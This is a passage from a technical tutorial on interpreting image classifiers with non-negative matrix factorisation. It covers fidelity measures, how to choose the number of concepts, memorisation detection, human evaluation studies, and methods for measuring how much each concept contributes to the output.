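The overlap is moderate even for large parts. On PASCAL-Parts, which provides part outlines for 16 kinds of object, three concepts for horses reached 29% for the head, 55% for the neck and torso, and 29% for the legs. A method trained on part outlines reached 47%, 67% and 38%. A different k might not close this gap, since much of it may come from the grid's low resolution.

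### Fidelity

Instead of comparing concepts with human outlines, one can measure fidelity, the match between the network head's outputs on SP and on V. For image i, let F(i) be the original output and F̂(i) the output on the reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues define two measures:

agreement = (number of images with the same predicted class) / (number of images)

relative error = Σ|F(i) − F̂(i)| / Σ|F(i)|

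For the relative error, F(i) is the score of the image's true class before the network converts scores into probabilities. A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose four photographs have class scores of 10, 8, 12 and 5, and the reconstruction gives 9, 8.5, 11 and 5.5. The absolute differences add up to 3 and the original scores to 35, so the relative error is about 8.6%. If the predicted class changes for one of the four, agreement is 75%.

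Agreement and relative error don't always change together. When no other class is close, a score can fall a long way without changing the prediction, but when two classes are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse it. Agreement suits a user who cares only about the label, and relative error suits one who wants to explain the score.

Neither measure is interchangeable with the reconstruction error. At the last block of ResNet-50, where the head is linear, replacing V with SP changes the class score by exactly the dot product of the average residual and the class weights. With class weights (1, −1, −0.5), an average residual of (0.1, −0.1, 0) changes the score by 0.2, but a residual of (0.1, 0.1, 0) changes it by 0. The two residuals have the same sum of squares, so they would count equally in an error curve.

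Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of fidelity for k from 5 to 50, in steps of 5. They used the last block of each of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. For each class, they fitted NMF, PCA and clustering to training images and tested them on other images. The evaluation took about 1,000 hours of computing.

PCA had the best fidelity on both measures. NMF was close behind at small k but fell further behind as k grew. According to Zhang and colleagues, NMF does worse than PCA because it cannot use negative values and has no equivalent of the average that PCA subtracts before the fit and adds back afterwards. Clustering had the worst fidelity because it describes each position by a single cluster and so discards how strongly the other concepts are present.

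Fidelity improved with k but remained imperfect. With 30 or more concepts, using the NMF or PCA approximation as the classifier reduced accuracy by 2 to 5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the approximation could replace the original network where correct explanations matter more than the last few per cent of accuracy, since the concepts would then explain the output exactly. Their agreement test considered only the top five classes, which probably makes it easier to pass than if all 1,000 classes were allowed.

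### Values used in practice

Published values of k range from 1 to about 50, and much of the variation comes from differences in purpose.

| Use | k | What the factorisation covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example code in Lucid | 6 | One photograph |
| Human study in ICE | 10 | The images of one class |
| CRAFT | 25 | Crops from the images of one class |

Six is a sensible number for one photograph because the photograph contains few distinct things, it gives NMF few rows, and a reader has to take in all the groups at once. The article *painting with concepts*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the groups in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* as a way to make interfaces more "human-scale". Goodfire uses NMF for a similar purpose, combining dozens of the hundreds of features active in an image into larger units such as "dog".

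For a whole class, the number of concepts fitted can exceed the number shown. In their human study, Zhang and colleagues fitted ten concepts per class but showed participants only the five with the highest weights for the class. Fel and colleagues used 25 in all their CRAFT experiments and generally displayed only the few most important ones. The remaining concepts absorb backgrounds and rare details that would otherwise contaminate the displayed ones. But a user who sees only five concepts may overestimate how much of the decision those five explain.

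Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the human study at other values, so it provides no evidence that ten is better than eight or fifteen. The same is true of the 25 concepts used in CRAFT.

### Rules for selecting k

The oldest approach is to plot the unexplained share of V against k and choose the k where the curve flattens. On the five-position matrix, this share falls from 32% at k = 1 to 0% at k = 2, so k = 2 is the obvious choice. Real activations contain noise and many small regularities, so the share usually keeps falling a little with each added concept, and the point where the curve flattens can be hard to find. A concept for something rare, like the collar in the earlier example, would also hardly lower the curve, even if the network relied on it.

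A fidelity target avoids some of these problems. The user decides, for example, that the prediction should stay the same for 95% of new photographs, and takes the smallest k that achieves this. Zhang and colleagues propose choosing k automatically from such a requirement. The rule only sets a minimum, because more concepts generally mean higher fidelity, and Zhang and colleagues warn that raising fidelity can make the concepts harder to interpret. The user also has to apply the rule separately to each class, and k may differ between classes.

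Repeating the stability test from the previous section at each k can also help, because both too few and too many concepts can make the result unstable. With the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), two concepts give several equally good answers, but three give only one. With the five-position matrix, two concepts give one answer and three give many. A good candidate for k is therefore a value at which the directions agree better than at the values on either side.

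Stability is a poor goal on its own, though, because a crude description can be very repeatable. In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) compared NMF with k-means clustering on ResNet-50 activations from ImageNet photographs. Clustering was more stable, scoring 0.01 against 0.09 for NMF (lower is better), but its reconstruction error was higher, at 0.50 against 0.40.

The following listing computes all of these quantities for a range of k. It continues the earlier code. Here, `acts` and `new_acts` come from the last block of `net`, a torchvision ResNet-50, and `y` is the class index.

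```python
B = net.fc.weight.detach().numpy().T   # class weights, (c, 1000)
b = net.fc.bias.detach().numpy()

def class_scores(A):                   # average over positions, then weigh
    return A.reshape(-1, h * w, c).mean(axis=1) @ B + b

V_new = flatten(new_acts)
F = class_scores(V_new)

for k in range(5, 55, 5):
    m = NMF(n_components=k, init="nndsvda", max_iter=2000).fit(V)
    R = m.transform(V_new) @ m.components_
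    F_hat = class_scores(R)
    unexplained = ((V_new - R) ** 2).sum() / (V_new ** 2).sum()
    agreement = (F.argmax(1) == F_hat.argmax(1)).mean()
    rel_error = np.abs(F - F_hat)[:, y].sum() / np.abs(F[:, y]).sum()
    stability = matched_cosines(fit(V, k, 0), fit(V, k, 1)).mean()
    print(k, unexplained, agreement, rel_error, stability)
```

The listing measures error and fidelity on new photographs because a large k can fit peculiarities of the original set. For an earlier layer, `class_scores` would have to run the rest of the network.

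### A rule that uses class labels

Hossain and colleagues choose k with the help of the class labels. Their system, G-CBM, is a classifier that runs overlapping patches of an image through a fixed network, scores them against NMF concepts, and predicts the class from the concepts. For each k from 6 to 16, they fit NMF to the training patches and compute

score(k) = (1/k) Σ Dᵢ − penalty(k)

Dᵢ is the share of the most common class among the 10% of patches that score highest on concept i. If 80% of a concept's top patches show ambulances and 20% show recreational vehicles, Dᵢ is 0.8. A concept for road surface, which occurs equally with both, would have a Dᵢ of 0.5. The penalty grows when the concepts with a Dᵢ of at least 0.6 are spread unevenly over the classes, for example when nearly all of them describe ambulances. The chosen k is the one with the highest score.

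They applied the rule to three networks and four sets of images, each with two classes. The ImageNet set contains ambulances and recreational vehicles, and the others contain photographs of melanomas and harmless moles. It selected these values:

| Images | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | MobileNet-V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| PH2 (skin) | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Derm7pt (skin) | 12 | 7 | 7 |
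| ImageNet, two classes | 8 | 16 | 10 |

For HAM10000 alone, the selected value ranges from 6 to 16, so the number of concepts can depend as much on the network as on the images. Three of the twelve values lie at the edge of the permitted range, so a wider search might have given different values.

The rule suits G-CBM, whose concepts have to separate two classes, but it is less suitable for describing a layer in general, because it penalises concepts that the classes share, such as skin or road. It cannot be used on images of a single class, because every Dᵢ would be 1. Hossain and colleagues kept k at the selected value while testing other settings, including the patch size, so their results do not show that this k works better than nearby values.

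Their experiments show that a single image may need far fewer concepts than the whole dataset. They set every concept score below a threshold to zero and retrained the classifier. On HAM10000, an average of 3.8 of the 9 concepts remained active per image, and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.885 to 0.909. On PH2, only 2 of the 10 remained active and F1 rose from 0.887 to 0.925, although PH2 has just 200 images, about 30 of them used for testing. If a large k makes each explanation too long, dropping weak scores may be better than lowering k.

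### Non-negative rank and memorisation

For an exact factorisation, mathematics does supply a natural k. The *non-negative rank* of V is the smallest k for which non-negative matrices S and P exist with SP = V. Without the sign constraint, the smallest k is the ordinary rank, which can be lower. Consider this matrix:

1 1 0 0

1 0 1 0

0 1 0 1

0 0 1 1

Rows 1 and 4 add up to the same vector as rows 2 and 3, so any row can be computed from the other three and the ordinary rank is 3. The non-negative rank is 4 because four of the ones each need their own concept: those in row 1, column 2; row 2, column 1; row 3, column 4; and row 4, column 3. A concept that contributed to two of these entries would need positive scores in both rows and positive weights in both columns. It would then also contribute to the entries where those rows and columns cross, but for every pair at least one of those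 crossing entries is zero.

This argument uses only the pattern of zeros. The *rectangle cover number* of such a pattern is the smallest number of concepts that can account for it, and the non-negative rank is never lower than this number.

The non-negative rank is of little direct use in choosing k, because it is NP-hard to compute and sensitive to small fluctuations in the activations. But Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, used an approximate version to detect networks that had memorised their training images instead of learning what the images of a class have in common.

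Collins and colleagues reasoned from how the ReLU acts on a batch of images. If the same channels are active for every image, the ReLU only switches off a fixed set of channels, and the layer acts on that batch as a linear function. If each image activates a different set, the layer processes the images very differently and the pattern of zeros becomes complicated, which tends to raise the non-negative rank. In a network that generalises well, pictures of the same class should have similar activations in the deep layers. They therefore expected the non-negative rank for such pictures to be low in that network, and high in one that had memorised them separately.

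To test this, they trained 60 eleven-layer CNNs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing a varying share of the labels with random ones. All the networks reached perfect accuracy on their training images, but those with more random labels had to memorise more. They then took 50 images of each class, replaced one layer's activations with an NMF reconstruction, and plotted accuracy against k. If a layer needs few concepts, accuracy rises at low k and the area under the curve is large.

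In deep layers, networks that had memorised more needed more concepts to reach the same accuracy. In early layers the networks behaved similarly, except that those trained on completely random labels began to differ at an earlier layer. PCA was less sensitive to memorisation because it recovered good accuracy with few directions even in networks that had memorised a lot.

They then trained 96 networks on the true labels with different training settings. The area under the NMF curve correlated at −0.82 with the gap between training and test performance. The correlation was −0.61 for a cruder test that switches off random channels, and PCA fell in between. In three further training runs, the area peaked at almost the same time as the test error reached its minimum, so one could use it to decide when to stop training. *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative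 Matrix Factorization* (2019), a thesis from the same institution, adds a theoretical upper bound on memorisation in terms of the non-negative rank.

The number of concepts, k, should depend on how many classes the images cover. In VGG-19, a few concepts in the three deepest layers were enough to preserve accuracy on images from one ImageNet class, but only a large k restored the original accuracy when images from many classes were factorised together. A k that works for one class will therefore be too small for a mixed set.

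At small k, the single-class reconstructions raised accuracy above the original network's. Collins and colleagues call this a denoising effect. Another interpretation is that directions fitted only to dogs tend to make every reconstruction look more like a dog, including reconstructions of dogs that the network originally misclassified. The approximation is then more accurate than the network but less faithful to it, and Zhang and colleagues' measure of agreement would rightly count each corrected mistake as a disagreement.

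### Splitting one concept instead of raising k

Suppose nine of ten concepts are clear and the tenth is a jumble. Raising k might separate the jumble, but it also refits the nine good concepts. Fel and colleagues propose splitting only the unclear one. In CRAFT, this takes three steps:

1. Take the 10% of crops that score highest on the unclear concept.
2. Run these crops through the network again, but stop at an earlier layer.
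3. Factorise the activations from that layer to obtain sub-concepts.

With 10,000 crops, the new factorisation would use 1,000 of them. The user can repeat the steps on any sub-concept that is still unclear, which produces a tree of concepts over several layers. Unlike the gymnast series, the tree is nested by design, at least in the sense that each set of sub-concepts comes from crops that contain the parent concept.

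Using an earlier layer is meant to avoid the blending of concepts near the output. If two things have nearly the same activations in the last layer, no value of k will separate them there. The user still has to choose k for each new factorisation, and anything in the selected crops besides the unclear concept can also become a sub-concept.

Fel and colleagues tested the idea on 73 unpaid volunteers, of whom 36 worked in machine learning. Each participant first saw 30 sets of five crops from the same class. Four crops in each set shared a concept, and participants had to find the fifth, which came from a different one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Half the sets used ordinary concepts and half used sub-concepts. Participants then saw 15 single crops, each belonging to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two suited the crop better.

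| Test | Experts | Non-experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the intruder, concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 74.8% (p = 0.18) | 67.0% (p = 0.043) |
| Preferred the sub-concept | 76.1% (p < 0.001) | 75.0% (p < 0.001) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Both groups found the intruder far more often than they would have by guessing, so the original concepts were already coherent. The improvement from splitting them was about five percentage points. It was not statistically significant for experts. For non-experts it was barely significant at the usual 0.05 level, and would not be significant after a standard correction for testing two groups.

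The preference for sub-concepts is much clearer, but also easier to explain, because a sub-concept is a narrower group whose members usually resemble a given crop more closely than the parent's members do. Sub-concepts from the same layer, or from an ordinary factorisation with a larger k, might have been preferred by a similar margin. Fel and colleagues tested neither, so their experiments support splitting an unclear concept but don't show whether the split works because of the earlier layer.

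## Showing, naming and testing concepts with people

People can't judge a concept direction or its scores until someone turns them into pictures. The kind of picture affects what viewers name the concept and can affect how well they do in a test.

### Score maps

The simplest display lays a heat map of the scores over the photograph. At the end of ResNet-50, this map has 49 values for 224 by 224 pixels, so most of what a viewer sees is interpolated. Collins and colleagues enlarge the maps by bilinear interpolation. If two neighbouring cells score 0 and 4, the enlarged map shows 2 halfway between them, although the network computed no value there. The resulting blobs only roughly match the object.

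Collins and colleagues sharpened the blobs with a conditional random field, which moves the boundary of a region towards edges in the photograph. On five sets of photographs, this raised the overlap between single-concept maps and the outlines of whole objects by 9 to 13 percentage points, for example from 65% to 76% for elephants. Sharpened maps are better for cutting out objects, but they make the layer appear to locate objects more precisely than it does, because the sharper outlines come from the photograph and not from the activations.

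Zhang and colleagues rescale the map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, then highlight only the regions above 0.5. If each photograph is rescaled separately, the viewer can't see how strong the concept is. For example, scores of 0, 1, 3 and 4 in one photograph become 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and so do scores of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 in another. The highlighted regions are the same size in both photographs, even though the second barely contains the concept.

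One remedy is to use the same scale for the whole set. Collins and colleagues highlight the top quarter of a concept's values across all the photographs, so a photograph without the concept can stay blank. Printing each photograph's highest raw score beside it also helps.

### Example pictures

Zhang and colleagues choose example photographs for a concept by averaging its scores over all positions and taking the photographs with the highest averages. This favours photographs in which the concept covers a large area. A photograph with a score of 4 at two of its 49 positions has an average of 0.16, while one with a score of 1 at twenty positions has an average of 0.41. The second ranks higher, although the concept is much stronger in the first. CRAFT shows the highest-scoring crops instead, which removes most of the surroundings.

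The viewer sees only the pictures with the strongest responses. A direction might respond strongly to dogs' ears and moderately to folded leather, and the five top pictures would all show ears. Adding a few random pictures from the middle of the range would reveal the leather.

To compare methods, *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* shows, for each class, the picture with the median score on one of its measures. This rule was fixed in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering examples.

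*Feature visualisation* avoids photographs altogether by computing a new image that excites a direction. For a concept direction p, Fel and colleagues search for the image x that maximises

(a(x) · p) × cos(a(x), p) − R(x)

where a(x) is the layer's activations averaged over positions. The dot product rewards a strong response, and the cosine rewards a response that contains little else. For the direction (2, 1, 0), the activations (4, 4, 4) have a larger dot product than (4, 2, 0), 12 against 10. Multiplying by the cosine reverses the order, to 9.3 against 10.

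The penalty R(x) discourages images that look like noise, so it partly determines how the result looks. Fel and colleagues report that the computed images reflect the same concepts as the top crops, but they judged this by eye.

### Tracing a score back to pixels

CRAFT scores whole crops, so it needs *attribution methods* to locate a concept within one. These methods produce heat maps of the pixels that influence a network's output, and many of them use derivatives, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. To apply such a method to the concept scores s, we need

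∂s/∂x = ∂s/∂v × ∂v/∂x

where x is the crop's pixels and v its activations. Standard software computes ∂v/∂x. The other factor, ∂s/∂v, is harder to obtain because the scores come from a solver that may take hundreds of steps.

*Implicit differentiation* ignores those steps and uses only the conditions that the final answer satisfies. With the directions P fixed, the best non-negative scores satisfy

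(sP − v)Pᵀ − m = 0 and m ∘ s = 0

Here m has one non-negative entry per concept. If a concept's score is positive, the concept's entry is zero. If the constraint holds the score at zero, the entry is the rate at which half the squared error would rise if that score increased.

Let F stand for the left-hand sides of both conditions. When v changes slightly, s and m must change so that F stays at zero, which gives

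∂(s, m)/∂v = −(∂F/∂(s, m))⁻¹ ∂F/∂v

Fel and colleagues state this equation for S and P together. They solve the equivalent linear system step by step instead of finding the inverse, which would take too much computation.

For the activations (4, 1, 0) and the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) from the section on solvers, the best scores are (1.8, 0), and m is (0, 0.8). A small change in v leaves the second score at zero. The first score changes by the dot product of that change with (2, 1, 0), divided by 5, so its derivative with respect to v is (0.4, 0.2, 0).

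Ordinary least squares ignores the non-negativity constraint and would give the second score a derivative of (−0.08, 0.17, 0.42). An attribution method would then draw a map for a concept whose score is zero. Fel and colleagues reject the pseudo-inverse, the standard shortcut, for this reason.

They pass the derivatives to Grad-CAM, an attribution method that weights a layer's channels by their derivatives. Its map has the same grid as that layer, so it can be as coarse as a score map. One can also cover patches of the picture one at a time and solve for the scores again each time, which needs no derivatives. Fel and colleagues warn that attribution maps can look useful and still be wrong, and this also applies to maps for concepts.

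### Reading a name into a set of pictures

Once someone has named a concept, they tend to see what the name suggests. Suppose a concept's top pictures show three ears, a brown paw and a folded blanket. Someone who has named it "ear" will probably treat the paw and blanket as mistakes, although the direction may represent brown fur or soft folds. The label "ski pants" in CRAFT's astronaut example is also an interpretation of a set of crops. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to label and that showing clusters of crops may encourage confirmation bias.

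When applied to a ResNet-50 with random weights, CRAFT produced concepts that mainly grouped image crops by colour. A viewer could easily call a group of green image crops "vegetation", although this network had learned nothing about plants.

The name of the class can also influence viewers. For a class called "Gray hair", *FACE* compares the top concepts from three methods. CRAFT's top concept highlights the hair, ICE's highlights the forehead, and FACE's highlights the facial features. Many viewers would find the map of the hair the most convincing because it matches the label, but that match is not evidence that the network uses hair.

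A correct answer in a test may not show what the person understood. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a study in which 72 people looked for the intruder in sets of five pictures. In one set, the intruder was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so someone could choose it for either reason. Participants also named sets of pictures in one or two words, which gives a better idea of what they had in mind.

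One can test a concept's name by using it to predict which new pictures will score high on that concept. One person writes the name, and another, who has not seen the scores, marks which of 50 random photographs fit it. If the name is right, the marked photographs should have the highest scores. Any exceptions show how to correct the name.

### Named and unnamed factors in a chess program

Chess allows a stricter test, because a program can often compute exactly where a named feature occurs on the board. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applied NMF to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its CNN has an 8 by 8 grid at every layer, with one cell per square, so the feature maps don't have to be enlarged to match the board. The researchers used 10,000 boards, so V had 640,000 rows and 256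 columns. They computed 36 factors in each of 20 blocks, or 720 in all.

Some factors had a clear meaning. One represented the player's possible diagonal moves, and another the opponent's. In the first layer, these covered only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right of the board. McGrath and colleagues explain that each step of the computation combines only neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to work out a long move. A factor in the third layer showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another appeared to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

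Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, or that some factors are too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier layers. The activations at a square may also no longer describe the area around it, because the network's design encourages but does not enforce this link.

The named factors were selected as highlights, so we can't infer from them what share of the 720 factors a person could name. Their interpretations held on most of the randomly chosen boards, but McGrath and colleagues consider an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. For the counting factor, one could add an opposing knight to a board and check whether the scores rise on the squares the knight can reach.

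### Names from a language model

Software can also name the concepts. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) first finds a concept, then chooses a word for it using CLIP, a pair of networks that represent pictures and text as vectors in the same space. A linear classifier learns to separate the vectors of pictures that contain the concept from those of other pictures. The software then applies this classifier to the vectors of 20,000 common English words and picks the highest-scoring word. This procedure returns a word even when the concept is a mix of unrelated things, so it is essential to check the labels with people, and the paper includes a user study of them.

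Language-Anchored Decomposition, the 2026 method from *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, starts with the concept names. For each class, the language model GPT-4o-mini generates 25 phrases of two or three words, such as "pointy ears" for cats. The phrases must not contain the class name, and filters remove generic terms and near duplicates.

The software then draws a small red circle at each place in the picture in turn, and CLIP measures how similar each marked picture is to the text "a photo of pointy ears". These similarities form one column of S, which stays fixed while the solver finds P. The scores for a new photograph come from the network's activations, without CLIP.

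The paper compares the methods on 500 ImageNet classes, using ResNet-34 and 25 concepts per class. Insertion measures how well the prediction recovers as the top concepts are added, and deletion measures how much it worsens as they are removed. Higher scores are better for both.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language-Anchored Decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
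| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| Same activations, scores learned by NMF | 0.942 | 0.507 |

The last row is the most informative comparison because it uses the same activations and changes only how the method obtains the scores. Fixing the scores in advance leads to different directions, and removing those directions changes the prediction much more.

However, neither measure shows whether the names are correct. If removing the direction named "maple neck" lowers the score for electric guitar, that direction affects the network's output, but it might represent the strings or the player's hand. The paper supports the names with example maps and reports no test with people.

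Some of those maps are convincing. On photographs of the retina, the concept "drusen-like structures" fell on the yellow deposits typical of macular degeneration. On photographs of skin, "irregular shape" formed a ring around a mole and left out its pigmented centre, which dermatologists consider more important. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" fell on the rock and water around a crocodile. The filters should have removed "cold blooded", because nothing in a photograph shows that an animal is cold-blooded.

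Starting with names also limits which concepts the method can find. A language model asked to describe shovels is unlikely to propose ski pants, so the method would probably have missed one of the two concepts that explained why the astronaut image in CRAFT was classified as a shovel.

### Matching a region to its concept

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people can recognise ICE's concepts. They recruited 157 people online and assigned each to one of nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three pairings of a network with an image set. In each trial, participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five example pictures. They had to choose the concept that matched the region, then describe each candidate in one or two words. After five practice trials, they completed 15 test trials.

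| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

Guessing would give 20% accuracy. NMF was more accurate than PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001 for each). It was significantly more accurate than clustering in only one setting, with Inception-V3 (p = 0.019), and the two methods were practically equal on the birds. The groups averaged about 17 people, so the study could have been too small to detect a modest advantage over clustering.

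The task was easier than ordinary use because each test photograph came from the 10% that scored highest on the target concept. This was done to avoid photographs without the concept, so the results apply to clear examples. Zhang and colleagues also excluded participants who scored below 20%. This probably raised PCA's results most, because its groups scored closest to chance.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, average reported confidence was 78.3% in the PCA group and 77.7% in the NMF group, although the NMF group was correct about twice as often. Asking people only whether they understand an explanation could miss a difference this large.

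Zhang and colleagues tested whether people agreed on a concept's meaning by converting their short descriptions into word vectors and comparing them between participants. The methods differed significantly only for the birds, where the average similarity was 0.70 for both NMF and clustering and 0.59 for PCA. But this measure would also be high if everyone wrote "feathers" for every concept.

*ConEx* (2026) addresses this problem in a 58-person study based on the same matching task. It also compares the descriptions of different concepts from the same class, which should differ, and asks participants whether each concept is recognisable.

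### Was the comparison fair to PCA?

Zhang and colleagues assume that only positive values represent concepts. This suits NMF, but in PCA both the positive and negative ends of a direction can have a meaning. In the five-position matrix used earlier, the direction (1, 0, −1) has a positive score at (2, 1, 0) and a negative one at (0, 1, 2). If (2, 1, 0) came from an ear and (0, 1, 2) from a patch of grass, the highest-scoring pictures would show only the ear.

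The sign of a PCA direction is also arbitrary, because reversing both the direction and its scores leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Participants saw only the five concepts with the highest weights, so a direction whose negative end supported the class would probably not be among them, even though the reversed direction might have been.

The highlighting could also be a problem, because it can mean different things for NMF and PCA. If NMF scores run from 0 to 4, rescaling them and applying the 0.5 threshold highlights positions that score above 2. If PCA scores run from −2 to 2, the same steps highlight every position that scores above 0, including those barely above average.

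These choices probably put PCA at a disadvantage, though we can't tell from the study how much of the gap they explain. A fairer test would treat the two ends of each direction as separate concepts. Without that test, the results show only that PCA directions are hard to understand when displayed like NMF concepts, not that they have no clear meaning.

Clustering is a better comparison because cluster centres are averages of non-negative activations, so they have no negative end. The evidence for NMF is much weaker in that comparison.

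### Predicting what the network will do

The matching task tests whether people can recognise a concept, as CRAFT's intruder test does. Fel and colleagues also used an existing benchmark with three classification problems to test whether concepts help people predict a network's output. Participants studied five pictures, each with the network's prediction and an explanation of it. They then predicted the network's output for seven new pictures without explanations, and repeated both steps twice. The *utility* of a method is its participants' average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a value above 1 means the explanations helped.

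| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best attribution method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

On huskies and wolves, CRAFT raised participants' average accuracy from about 62% to 94%. The best attribution method, Grad-CAM, reached 82%. Participants need to notice the classifier's bias in this task, and a few concepts may be enough to reveal such a simple rule.

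CRAFT's lead on leaves was only about one percentage point, too small to mean much with 32 people in its group. The comparison with attribution methods is also less direct than it looks in the table, because Fel and colleagues list new participants only for CRAFT and ACE. The other scores appear to come from the original benchmark study.

On foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted the network's choice about 52% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw none. No explanation method did better than training without explanations. This may be because the two kinds of fox have similar parts, so a concept such as "ear" does not help people predict which one the network will choose. Fel and colleagues did not test this, and say only that the problem needs more work.

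Adding maps of where the concepts lay helped with huskies and wolves, made little difference with leaves and did not help with foxes. *FaCT* (2025) also found a benefit from showing locations, using B-cos networks, which are designed to let people trace outputs back to pixels. Its 38 volunteers rated how interpretable concepts were on a five-point scale, and their ratings of early-layer concepts were about half a point higher when they saw the locations. This comparison included only concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less when people saw just the pictures. Low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same things again, so the maps may not account for the whole increase.

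## Measuring which concepts drive the network's output

A concept can be easy to recognise but hardly affect the network's output, like the asphalt in the earlier police van example. Measuring a concept's effect requires a separate calculation that involves the network head. This calculation is exact for the last layer of many CNNs, but for earlier layers there are only estimates, which can disagree.

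### The exact case

After the last block of ResNet-50, the head averages the activations over positions, multiplies the average by a list of class weights w and adds a constant b. Zhang and colleagues leave out the *softmax*, the final step that turns class scores into probabilities. For one photograph, the output for a class is then

output = mean(V)w + b

where mean(V) is the average of the photograph's rows in V. Substituting V = SP + U gives

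output = mean(S)Pw + mean(U)w + b

P is the same at every position, so we can take it outside the average. As before, Pw contains each concept's weight for the class. These weights are the same for every photograph, while the average scores vary.

We treat the five-position matrix used earlier as coming from a single photograph, call the direction (2, 1, 0) "ear" and (0, 1, 2) "grass", and set w = (2, 1, −1) and b = 0.

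| Concept | Weight | Average score | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ear | 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Grass | 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The contributions add up to 3.2. The average activations are (1.6, 1.6, 1.6), and multiplying them by w also gives 3.2, because this factorisation has no residual. Both concepts have the same average score, but the contribution from ear is five times as large as that from grass and has the opposite sign.

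Comparing contributions is safer than comparing weights, because the weights depend on the scale of the directions. For example, doubling the ear direction changes its weight from 5 to 10 but leaves its contribution at 4.

A concept's large contribution to a class also may not explain why the network chose that class over another. Suppose a rival class has the weights (2, 1, 0). Ear's weight is 5 for both classes, so it cannot affect which one wins. Grass has a weight of −1 for the original class and 1 for the rival, and the rival wins by 4.8 to 3.2 entirely because of grass. To explain a choice between two classes, one should replace w with the difference between their class weights.

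### What the residual contributes

The term mean(U)w belongs to no concept. For example, the position (0, 3, 0) has best scores (0.5, 0.5) and reconstruction (1, 1, 1). With w = (2, 1, −1), the head outputs 3 for the original activations and 2 for the reconstruction. Ear contributes 2.5 and grass −0.5, and the remaining 1 of the original output comes from the residual, (−1, 2, −1).

A chart of concept contributions would leave out a third of the output here. When the head is linear, the chart can include the residual's contribution as an extra bar beside the concepts. If that bar is longer than most of the others, the ranking of concepts explains little about the network's output for the photograph.

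### Derivatives for other heads

Behind an earlier layer, the head contains more convolutions and ReLUs, so a concept's effect can vary from one photograph to the next. Zhang and colleagues then estimate its weight with a method taken from TCAV. They add a small multiple ε of the direction p to the activations a, subtract the same amount, and compare the outputs of the head h:

[h(a + εp) − h(a − εp)] / 2ε

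This is a *directional derivative*, the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along the concept direction. They average it over positions and photographs, and recommend using photographs related to the concept because the derivative may be quite different for unrelated ones.

A derivative describes only very small changes. Suppose either an ear or a muzzle is enough for the network to recognise a dog, and the head computes

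output = min(1, ear score + muzzle score)

which a ReLU network can do. In a photograph where both scores are 1, the output is 1 and both derivatives are zero, since a slightly weaker ear makes no difference. Ranking by derivatives would put both concepts last, although removing both would bring the output down to 0.

Fel and colleagues also object on practical grounds that the derivatives of neural networks are noisy, and expect the noise to grow as the chosen layer gets further from the output.

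### Random masks and total Sobol indices

CRAFT makes large changes instead. For each concept it draws a random *mask* between 0 and 1 and multiplies the concept's score by it, so 0 removes the concept and 1 leaves it alone. The head then runs on the altered reconstruction:

Y = h((S ∘ M)P)

Here M holds one mask per concept. After many draws, one asks how much of the variation in Y depends on concept i. The answer is its *total Sobol index*:

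Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance of the output when only Mᵢ varies and the other masks are fixed, averaged over many settings of those masks. If a concept doesn't affect the head's output, its index is 0.

In the example with the ear and the muzzle, the variance of Y is 1/18 and the numerator is 1/30 for each concept, so both indices are 0.6. Of each 0.6, 0.4 is the effect of the concept by itself and 0.2 comes from its interaction with the other concept. The two indices add up to 1.2 because both include the interaction. The masks therefore reveal importance that the derivatives did not.

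Fel and colleagues use evenly spread masks instead of purely random ones. They combine these with the Jansen estimator, which redraws one mask at a time and measures the squared change in the output. The listing below continues the earlier code and applies this method to one photograph. In it, `class_scores` is the head and `y` is the class index.

```python
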